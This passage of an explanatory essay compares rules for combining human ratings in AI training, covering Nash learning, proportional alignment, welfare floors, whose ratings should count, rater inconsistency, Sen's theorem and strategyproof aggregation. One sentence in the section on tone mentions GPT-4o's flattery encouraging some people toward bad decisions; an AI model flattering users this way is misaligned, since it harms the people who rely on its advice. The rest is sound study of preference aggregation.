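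If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always gives that answer. In the 60/40 example, the model would always give answer a, although 40% of raters rank it last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of the majority makes no difference, so a shift in support from 49.9% to 50.1% can completely reverse what the model does.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole models. It looks for the model whose answers a random rater is most likely to prefer when each model is compared with its own strongest rival. In practice, the developer trains the model against opponents generated from its own earlier versions and penalises both sides for drifting from the starting model.

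Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(½ + o(1)) × η

where η again measures how reliably raters' choices follow their utilities, and the o(1) term vanishes as η grows. This matches the best guarantee that any rule can give with one comparison per rater. The bound also holds under a limit on drift, compared with the best model within the same limit, whereas ordinary training can then do far worse. This is a strong reason to prefer Nash learning if a company cares about the average and has only anonymous comparisons. It gives no particular protection to a small group, whose losses may hardly affect the average.

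### Answers in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues propose that each answer's probability should reflect the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random each time and gives that person's favourite answer, would achieve this exactly. But pairwise votes don't reveal people's first choices. The two populations in the best-of-three example have identical pairwise votes, but a third of people rank b first in one and nobody does in the other.

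Pairwise votes do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer an answer to some rival, at most 40% can rank it first. Kim and colleagues take the lowest such figure for each answer as its limit and set

probability of an answer = its limit / the sum of all the limits

In the 60/40 example, the limits for a, b and c are 60%, 40% and 0%, so the rule reproduces the first-choice shares exactly. In general, each answer's probability is at least its first-choice share divided by the sum of the limits, which the company can calculate from its own data. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee this kind of proportionality and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. Their method has a setting that shifts it gradually from one aim to the other.

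One test compared the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, scoring each by how often people would prefer its pick to a random film. Ordinary training won 78% of the time and Nash learning 77%, but each gave at least one group's favourite film no chance of being picked. The fully proportional rule won only 60% of the time, but it gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, on average across repeated runs.

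The trade-off varied more when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On questions about favourite colours, simulated raters would prefer the proportional model's answer to the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. On prompts where GPT-4.1 stood in for groups with different tastes in style, the figures were 84% and 85%, and the worst-represented group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% with DPO. Real users' tastes could fall anywhere between these cases. Training the proportional model took about as much computation as the usual reward-model method and more than DPO.

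Proportionality keeps a minority's favourite from disappearing, but it doesn't direct that answer to the people who want it. In the 60/40 example, someone who prefers answer b still gets answer a 60% of the time. How strongly people prefer an answer doesn't affect how often the model gives it. The rule is also a poor fit for questions of fact, because if a fifth of raters preferred a false answer, the model would give it about a fifth of the time.

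### A cap on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep average welfare as the objective but set a floor under each person's welfare:

maximise average welfare, subject to (welfare of j) ≥ (floor for j) for every person j

Choosing a model subject to a floor on each person's welfare is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently, because each person's welfare is linear in the impact vector that summarises the model's choices. A floor of 0 means that nobody does worse than if the model flipped a coin for every choice. The designer could instead let each person fall below that level by at most 5% of the best welfare they could get, or set floors for groups. Raising a common floor as far as possible gives the max–min rule.

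In the earlier example of two people who both like warmth but value length at −2 and 1, maximising total welfare gives the first person 0.75 and the second 0. With a floor of 0.1, the model picks the longer answer in 20% of the choices about length, so the second person gets 0.1 and the first gets 0.55. The floor in effect gives the second person's preferences twice the weight of the first's. The highest floor that both people can reach is 0.25. At that level, the model picks the longer answer half the time, and total welfare falls from 0.75 without a floor to 0.5.

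The researchers applied these rules to real people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, which language-model response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. They fitted a preference vector to each participant and calculated how well each rule would serve that person.

For language-model responses, some participants did worse than with a coin flip when the model maximised average welfare, and also under ordinary training and random dictatorship. With a cap, nobody fell below the chosen floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. A few people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor gained extra influence, and everyone else's welfare would have risen if one of these people had left the data. Estimates of one person's preferences are noisy, so floors would be easier to enforce for large groups than for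 individuals.

The other datasets show how the welfare a rule loses depends on the kind of disagreement. The table gives this loss for random dictatorship compared with maximising the average. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of participants who favour each option.

| Choice | Main disagreement | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | How much each feature matters | 66 points | 15.7% |
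| Language-model responses | Whether a feature is good or bad | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | How much each feature matters | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Whether a feature is good or bad | 41 points | 41.8% |

When participants chose consistently, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly in all four datasets than ordinary training or maximising the average did. It probably benefits people whose preferences are far from the average, since each of them decides some of the model's choices. People near the average lose welfare, and they lose the most on trolley problems, where majorities are smallest.

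Random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues generally did not find this pattern in their data.

### A small group with a strong preference

The Pell Grant example has this pattern, with 20% of students gaining ten units from the information and 80% losing one, so it shows clearly how the rules differ. The table below treats it as a single choice between including the information and leaving it out. It assumes that students rate consistently, that the company knows what each rule requires, and that nothing limits drift from the starting model. For the max–min rule and the harm cap, it measures welfare relative to a coin flip.

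A cap on each person's loss can protect the mild majority as well as the needy minority. If the cap let nobody do worse than with a coin flip, the chatbot would have to include the information exactly half the time, because any other frequency would harm one side. The table uses a looser cap, which lets each person lose up to 0.25 units. A real chatbot makes many kinds of choices, so a group could make up for a loss on one kind with a gain on another.

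| Rule | How often the chatbot includes the information | Average gain over never including it | What decides the small group's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (ordinary training) | Never | 0 | How many people are on each side |
| Average welfare | Always | 1.2 | Whether its total gain exceeds the others' total loss |
| Worst-off group (max–min) | Half the time | 0.6 | Whether it counts as a group, and the baseline for welfare |
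| Nash welfare | Always if everyone starts from 5, never if everyone starts from 2 | 1.2 or 0 | How large the gains and losses are relative to what people already have |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Never | 0 | Whether it can win a majority |
| Proportional alignment | 20% of the time | 0.24 | Its share of the population |
| Average welfare with a harm cap of 0.25 | 75% of the time | 0.9 | How much harm the cap allows to the majority |

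## Whose ratings should count for behaviour that everyone sees?

An aggregation rule combines whatever ratings the company feeds into it, so the choice of raters can matter as much as the choice of rule. That choice depends on why a company should follow anyone's ratings in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons: a rating can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence, or carry authority. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on ratings.)

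### Extension, evidence and authority

If ratings extend the designers' judgement, raters apply it to more cases than the designers have time for, and designers can overrule ratings they think are wrong. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on ratings. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff.

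If ratings are evidence, designers can learn from them. They might learn a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's view, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters then have a reason to reconsider.

If ratings carry authority, raters are entitled to decide because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. A lone annotator has no such entitlement, but Coyne suggests that a group can gain it by representing the population, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the company agrees to follow its decisions.

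| Why the rating matters | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Take the majority's answer and treat disagreement as error |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree with one another | Usually take the majority's answer |
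| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement, because disagreement is part of what the company is measuring | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement with the designers or among raters | Use a fair procedure, such as majority vote |

A company that mixes these approaches can defeat its own purpose. If it wants to know what the public thinks but drops raters who disagree with its staff, it learns only what people who agree with the staff think. If it then presents the result as the public's view, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while still controlling that behaviour. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear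 whose standard to apply. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree.

### A dose, a tone and a home address

When a user reports that the model gave the wrong dose of a medicine, the rating matters as evidence about a fact. Whether the dose is safe doesn't depend on how many people liked the answer, so one pharmacist's correction should outweigh a thousand thumbs up. It should usually outweigh the designers' opinion too, since they seldom know more about medicine than the pharmacist does.

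There is no correct answer to whether the model should sound excited or neutral. Coyne favours extension here, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because the company owns the product and its reputation depends on how the product talks. He sees no moral need to consult anyone else. That seems right for exclamation marks, but the company is also deciding about harm when a tone encourages people to make bad decisions, as GPT-4o's flattery did with some people.

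Some requests could harm a third party, such as when a user asks the model to work out from photographs where a former partner now lives. The user may reward a helpful answer, but the person it endangers can't rate it because they aren't in the conversation. Under extension, the company's policy determines how the model responds, and the company is plainly responsible for the result. If ratings are evidence, the company should ask people who know how such information gets misused, including people who have been stalked. Coyne argues that a diverse group matters more here than a proportional one, because people in different situations notice different harms. If ratings carry authority, a representative group should decide how to balance the danger against legitimate reasons for finding someone, such as delivering court papers. The company could also combine the last two approaches, using evidence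 to estimate the risk and a representative group to decide how much risk to accept.

Coyne therefore recommends separate raters, instructions and aggregation for each kind of question. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give accuracy, tone and harm when they conflict. Meta's researchers made a similar decision when they set the weights on hearts, helpfulness and safety.

### Claims to a say

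One reason to count users' ratings is that users know what they were trying to do. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call them the best experts on answers to their own prompts. But this is a much stronger reason to let their ratings shape the answers they get than the answers other people get.

People affected by a model have a claim to be counted whether or not they use it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, which can include the public at large. This would cover the former partner in the example above, as well as users who never give ratings. Since a popular model affects almost everyone a little, the company also has to decide how much each person's stake counts. Bachmann and colleagues accept that these weights may differ between decisions and propose setting them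 democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, though someone would still have to choose the council.

Experts have a strong claim to have their ratings count on questions of fact. Their claim is weaker on questions of value, where they can describe the consequences of an answer but have no special right to choose between them. Members of a representative sample have a claim because they stand in for everyone, including people who would never rate a response, though as individuals they have no better claim than anyone outside the sample. A group that makes up 2% of the public would have about 20 members in a sample of 1,000, and could lose every vote. Coyne notes that both evidence and authority can justify giving a minority group extra weight.

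The four claims can lead to different answers to the same question. In the Pell Grant example, a vote among the chatbot's users leaves out the grant information, as does a vote among a representative sample of them if each member votes for their own convenience. Weighting students' votes by how much the answer affects them adds the information, and financial-aid advisers would probably include it too.

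### Who gives ratings, and why

Companies publish little about who uses their feedback buttons. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data-science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs up or down.

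Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, the most common motive was contributing to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use of the product and reporting faults. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Of 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features, about a third said they hadn't known about them, which was the most common reason given.

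Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited people through their own social media accounts, AI forums and a paid survey site, and they warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT was only six months old at the time, so its users have probably changed a good deal since. Some of the findings depend less on the sample because they concern the design of the rating buttons. People had to use ChatGPT before they could rate it, couldn't revise a rating later, and had no way to discuss an answer with other users before rating it.

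Paid annotators don't represent the public either. Mishra (2023) notes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour in those countries was cheap. Adding their ratings to those of keen users makes the pool more varied but still not representative.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Even people whose ratings should count may give ratings that don't reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a view only when asked, influenced by how the question is worded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in two collections of ratings.

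In the first, called PRISM, one person rated the same routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The dataset had 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which one person had rated both, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The researchers examined 44 of these differences where the exchanges were exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

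In the second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

Random answers alone would do limited damage. If 60% of careful raters prefer answer A to B, and half of the pool clicks at random, A still gets 55% of the votes, and its lead in a reward model's scores falls from 0.41 to 0.20. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

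These results show that a company can change what its model treats as harmful by choosing which raters to filter out, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Part of the pattern may be arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company can't avoid it by excluding some type of person. A consistency check also can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the company meant informative.

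### Weighting raters by inferred quality

A company can try to infer which users rate carefully and give their ratings more weight. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two models, one known to be stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random. Their formula is

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full attention. If μ is 74%, a user with η at 0.5 picks the stronger model's answer 62% of the time. An expectation–maximisation algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each user's level from their past ratings. The company trains only on ratings from users who seem attentive enough.

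Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points, depending on the dataset and the mix of users.

The main objection is that the method can mistake dissent for carelessness. Suppose a user likes the weaker model's plainer style and picks the stronger model's answer in only 15 of 50 comparisons. Someone flipping a coin would pick it that rarely in only about one of every 300 sets of 50, so the user clearly has a preference. But η can't go below zero, so the formula's best fit treats this user as a coin-flipper, and the filter removes their ratings. If a whole community shares that taste, the filter removes all of its members' ratings. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because every simulated user, when paying attention,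 followed the same reward model.

Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs between them, which would help if the company could identify the dissenting group. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items to check whether people answer consistently, which would distinguish a steady dissenter from someone answering at random. This check is easier to run with paid annotators than with users, who choose their own prompts and don't have to answer twice.

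Whether it is a mistake to filter out raters who disagree also depends on why their ratings matter. If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, a rater who dissents is doing the job badly. If the question is one of fact, persistent disagreement with experts is a reason to give a rater's answers less weight, though the experts can be wrong. If the ratings are meant to measure a community's views, or carry authority over how the model behaves, removing dissenters changes the result the company set out to obtain.

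### Sen's theorem

Another approach is to let people decide matters that are their own business. The economist Amartya Sen showed that even a very small amount of such freedom can conflict with unanimous preferences. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most people are "nosey enough" to care. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings into a social ranking, and it has three conditions:

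- The rule has to work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking. This is the Pareto principle, the same as Arrow's unanimity condition.
- At least two people each have one pair of options over which their own preference decides the social ranking. Sen calls this minimal liberalism.

No rule can meet all three conditions and always leave at least one option that no other option beats. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require independence, so it also applies to rules that take other options into account when comparing two.

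Sen's example involves two men, one prudish and one not, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives the men's rankings. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The other man's first choice is for the prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

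The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and he has the right to decide between those two options, so nobody reading it beats the prude reading it. The other man would rather read it than have nobody read it, and he has the same right over his own reading, so his reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man read it, so the prude reading it wins that comparison, and each of the three options loses to another.

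### Two users who care what the other is told

The same conflict can arise between two users of an AI model. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a setting that controls whether the model gives them frank answers about recreational drugs. Ada thinks frank answers are dangerous, especially for Ben, whom she considers reckless. Ben thinks everyone should get them, and that Ada needs them more than he does. They rank the four possible outcomes as follows:

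| Who gets frank answers | Ada's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 4th |
| Only Ada | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Ben | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

Ada prefers to turn frank answers off for herself, and Ben prefers to turn them on for himself, whatever the other does. If each controls their own setting, only Ben gets frank answers, although both would prefer that only Ada got them. The company therefore cannot give them the outcome they both prefer without overriding their control over their own conversations.

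Ada and Ben conflict only because each cares about the other's conversations. The company could ignore such preferences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about what other people should have, and argued that counting external ones can deny people equal treatment. If the company counted only personal preferences, individual settings would satisfy both users, because Ada wants frank answers off for herself and Ben wants them on for himself. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as envy and malice. Excluding those would not resolve this conflict, because Ada is worried about Ben and bears him no malice.

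Geist points out that this reply requires knowing people's reasons as well as their rankings, and that a preference about someone else's life may express a legitimate social concern. If Ada fears that Ben will take drugs and then drive, her preference is partly about road safety. A company that ignored every preference about other people's conversations would also ignore objections to the model helping users find a former partner's address. Paid annotators mostly judge answers meant for other people, so the company could count most of their ratings only as evidence of what users want or what causes harm, not as preferences.

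The choice also affects how we measure an externality. If a rating makes Ben's answers franker but leaves Ada's the same, it harms Ada when her utility includes her dislike of what Ben is told, but not when her utility covers only her own conversations.

Another reply, which Geist attributes to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is to let people waive their rights. In the book example, if the prude gives up his right not to read the book, no other option beats the one in which he reads it, and both men prefer that to the other man reading it. Ada and Ben would need a deal binding on both. If Ada turned frank answers on in return for Ben turning his off, Ben would want to turn his on again, which would leave Ada with her worst outcome. A company could enforce such deals between two users who know each other, but it could hardly do so among millions of strangers.

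### Does the theorem apply to model training?

Mishra applies Sen's theorem to training on ratings and concludes that no model trained democratically can respect every user's private preferences. In his example, two raters consider three statements a model might make about a political party:

1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party is complicated and doesn't fit either description.

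Rater A ranks the statements 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts statement 3 above statement 1 and statement 2 above statement 3, and that this conflicts with the Pareto principle.

These rankings produce no such inconsistency. The only preference both raters share is for statement 3 over statement 1, which agrees with the ranking Mishra derives from their rights, so the order 2, 3, 1 satisfies every condition he applies. To reproduce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. But B wants the model to say that the party is not fascist, so B is unlikely to rank the opposite statement first.

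A different example could fix the arithmetic but not the premise about rights. Sen's rights cover pairs of options that differ only in something private to one person, such as the colour of that person's walls. If a shared model gives everyone the same statement about a party, no choice between statements is private to one rater. Ada and Ben have private choices only because the model can treat them differently through a setting or some other personal layer.

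Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that every rule fails for some combination of preferences, which may not be the preferences people actually have. It therefore can't support Mishra's further claim that any model trained on ratings will be misaligned with every user in some way. A simpler argument supports part of his conclusion. If two people want different answers to the same prompt and the model has to answer both alike, at least one will be disappointed. His recommendation that companies disclose their voting rules doesn't depend on the theorem, since any such rule favours some people over others.

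### Asking the public about the rules

A company can also ask people what rules the model should follow, instead of inferring rules from their ratings of answers. Ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, and they come from real conversations. But a user who gives a thumbs down rarely says what general rule the rating should support, and doesn't consider how that rule would affect others. A group discussing a written rule can include people who don't use the product, hear from those the rule might harm, and change its mind.

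OpenAI has tried a method that falls between the two. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

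Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's views, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because the language model was trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document.

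The exercise involved little deliberation. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that it didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English. The public had a more direct role in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Coyne, an outside group chosen to be representative selected the principles, and a language model then applied them when judging answers. The group's decisions could shape the training itself, although the model still had to interpret them.

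Companies still write the rules for model behaviour, and public input supplements them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI says it is still investing in methods such as collective alignment. Anthropic staff helped write the equivalent document for Claude, called a constitution, and one of them, Carlsmith (2026), describes the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability.

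Cooper and Zafiroglu doubt that discussing rules for a model's answers would change this balance of power, and want companies to discuss with the public what the models are for. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both AI companies and national governments. A similar assembly could consider rules for a model's behaviour. Giving its decisions legal force might be difficult in the United States, where, according to Frazier (2026) in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regulating the contents of documents that set such rules raises First Amendment problems. The assembly's authority might then depend on the company agreeing to follow its decisions, as Coyne's account requires.

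## What happens when people rate strategically?

Every rule for combining ratings depends on what users choose to report, so a user who knows the rule may get a model they like better by misreporting. Suppose training sets answer length to the mean of the reports from the three users who wanted lengths of 0, 0.4 and 0.5. Honest reports produce a length of 0.3. The third user wants longer answers and can report 1 instead of 0.5. This raises the length to 0.467, which is close to the third user's ideal but makes the first user much worse off.

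The second user can retaliate by reporting 0.2 instead of 0.4, which brings the model back to exactly 0.4. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, because the first user's report is already at the bottom of the scale and the third user's is at the top.

| Rule and reports | Length | First user's loss | Second user's loss | Third user's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
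| Mean, third user reports 1 | 0.467 | 0.218 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| Mean, third reports 1 and second reports 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Median, everyone honest | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The last row uses the median, the middle report, and nobody can gain by lying. The third user wants a length above 0.4, but any report above 0.4 leaves the median unchanged, and any report below 0.4 can only lower it. The first user has the same problem in the other direction, and the second already has their ideal length. The total loss is 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the mean when everyone reports honestly. In this example, the mean's loss also rises to 0.17 once everyone who can gain by exaggerating does so.

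### When the median works

The median is strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. The loss doesn't have to be squared or symmetric. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that a family of rules shares this property. To build one for n users, the designer adds n − 1 fixed "phantom" reports to the real ones and takes the median of the combined set. With three users, phantoms at 0 and 1 cancel out and give the ordinary median, while two phantoms at 0 give the shortest length that anyone wants. Moulin showed that these are the only strategyproof rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike and never pick an outcome that everyone would want to move in the same direction.

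If each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the median can produce up to twice the total loss of the mean. For example, if 51 of 100 users want a length of 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0 and the total loss is 49, compared with about 25 under the mean. If the loss were the unsquared distance, the median would give the lowest possible total.

Many disagreements don't fit on a single line, though. Raters comparing three answers about a political party might rank them in any order, in which case no answer is in the middle.

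### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently, in 1973 and 1975, why that restriction matters. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, accepts every possible ranking and can produce at least three different winners, then either one person always decides the result or somebody can gain by lying in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise.

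The Borda count, which ordinary training implicitly follows, is easy to manipulate. In the earlier 60/40 example, b wins with a Borda score of 0.7 against 0.6 for a, although the majority ranks a first, b second and c last. Members of the majority can help a by pretending to prefer c to b. If more than a third of them do this, b's score falls below 0.6 and a wins. They only need to know that marking down the main rival helps their favourite, not how the training method works in detail.

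Adding chance to a rule widens the options only a little. In 1977 Gibbard proved that a rule combining rankings with chance can be strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. One kind lets a single person's ranking determine the result, and the other only ever chooses between two fixed answers.

### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to model training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with methods that fit a separate reward to each rater and then combine the rewards. Suppose a company adds two raters' rewards and picks the answer with the higher total. Answer A has 0.5 units of warmth and 0.5 units of brevity, while answer B has 0.75 units of warmth and no brevity. The first rater values only warmth and the second only brevity, both at 1 per unit. If both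 are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like warmth, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A very similar lie works against max–min training, which favors whichever group is worst off. The rater exaggerates how badly answer A serves them, and the method switches to answer B because they now appear to be the worst off.

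The damage can be far greater. Suppose 100 raters each value accuracy at 0.01 per unit, and one rater values only humour, at 1 per unit. Answer A has almost exactly one unit of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of humour, and slightly more units of something nobody values, such as emoji, than A has of accuracy. The rater who values humour claims to value only emoji, at 1 per unit. B now appears slightly better than A, so the model gives B, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can cause a loss arbitrarily close to the maximum possible, even with unlimited data.

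This example works only if one rater can claim a preference as strong as the real preferences of the other hundred combined. A company would prevent this by putting everyone's rewards on a common scale. The first lie, about brevity, would still work, because it works even when each rater's overall strength of preference is fixed.

### At most 1/k of the best welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters and no restrictions on their preferences, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. With 100 raters, that is 1%. Collecting more ratings doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the incentive to lie rather than a shortage of data.

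The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Give every answer a feature of its own, so that raters can value the answers in any way.
2. Convert each voter's ranking into rewards of 1 for the first choice, just under 1 for the second, and almost 0 for the rest.
3. Run the training method on these rewards and let the answer it picks win the vote.

If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. The rule must also be able to elect at least three different answers. Otherwise, in some cases all the raters would agree on their top two answers and the method would pick something they all considered nearly worthless. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the same rater always decides which answer wins.

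Suppose this rater's favourite answer is everyone else's last choice, and the rater's second choice is everyone else's first. The method picks the favourite, which is worth 1 to this rater and almost nothing to the others, even though the second choice would have been worth about 1 to all k people.

For methods that use chance, the researchers consider raters who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Picking a random rater's favourite pleases one person, while the shared second choice would please everyone. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that a rule guided by one person's ranking must pick that person's favourite. A rule could instead draw a rater at random and flip a coin between that rater's top two answers. Nobody would gain by lying to it, and in this example it would achieve about half the best possible welfare. One can close the gap, at least for rules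 that use only rankings, by moving the shared choice further down a long list of answers that each rater likes almost equally. Any such rule picks the shared answer less often as that list gets longer.

### The median of fitted rewards

To do better than 1/k, a method has to assume something about the preferences or the available models. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth and brevity. They also assume that the model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others, so that the possible combinations form a box. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

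1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward to each rater's comparisons separately. This gives each rater a list of estimated weights, one per feature.
2. Draw a region around each list that probably contains the rater's true weights. The region shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Since the true weights could lie anywhere in their regions, this produces a set of possible medians.
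4. Score each candidate model by the welfare it would deliver under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median matters, so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the best model is as warm as possible, whether that weight is 0.1 or 10. A rater who likes warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because their honest weight is already positive and a larger one can't change the median's sign.

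Real estimates contain errors, and an error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero, which gives raters a small reason to misreport. The most that rater i can gain is

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The factor κ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the things a model might do. They have to cover every possible model, and not only the best one, because a lie could push training in any direction. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain.

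The shortfall from the best average welfare is at most

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the guarantee. For the language-model dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, with 2,387 people and about 57 comparisons each, k/√n is about 316, so the guarantee would say nothing useful unless the constants were tiny.

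The first term vanishes as more raters join if people's weights are spread evenly around their average, because the median then approaches the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim this for any distribution without extreme outliers, which is too general. In the Pell Grant example, the median value of the information is −1 and the average is 1.2, however many students rate, so this method would leave the grant out.

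The box assumption is also hard to satisfy. For example, warmer answers tend to be longer, and a model that can't separate warmth from length can't produce every combination the method assumes. A rater could then misreport a view on length to get more warmth, as the first rater did with brevity.

### Menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their preferences. They work with the impact vector, which summarizes a model's effect on everyone's welfare. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it behaves as if it offered each person a menu of possible impacts and gave them their favourite. Each person's menu can depend on other people's reports but not on their own.

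In the three-user example, the first two users report 0 and 0.4. Under the median, the third user's menu is every length from 0 to 0.4, and an honest report of 0.5 gets the best item on it, 0.4. Under the mean, the menu runs from 0.133 to 0.467. The best item is 0.467, but an honest report gets 0.3, so the third user has a reason to lie.

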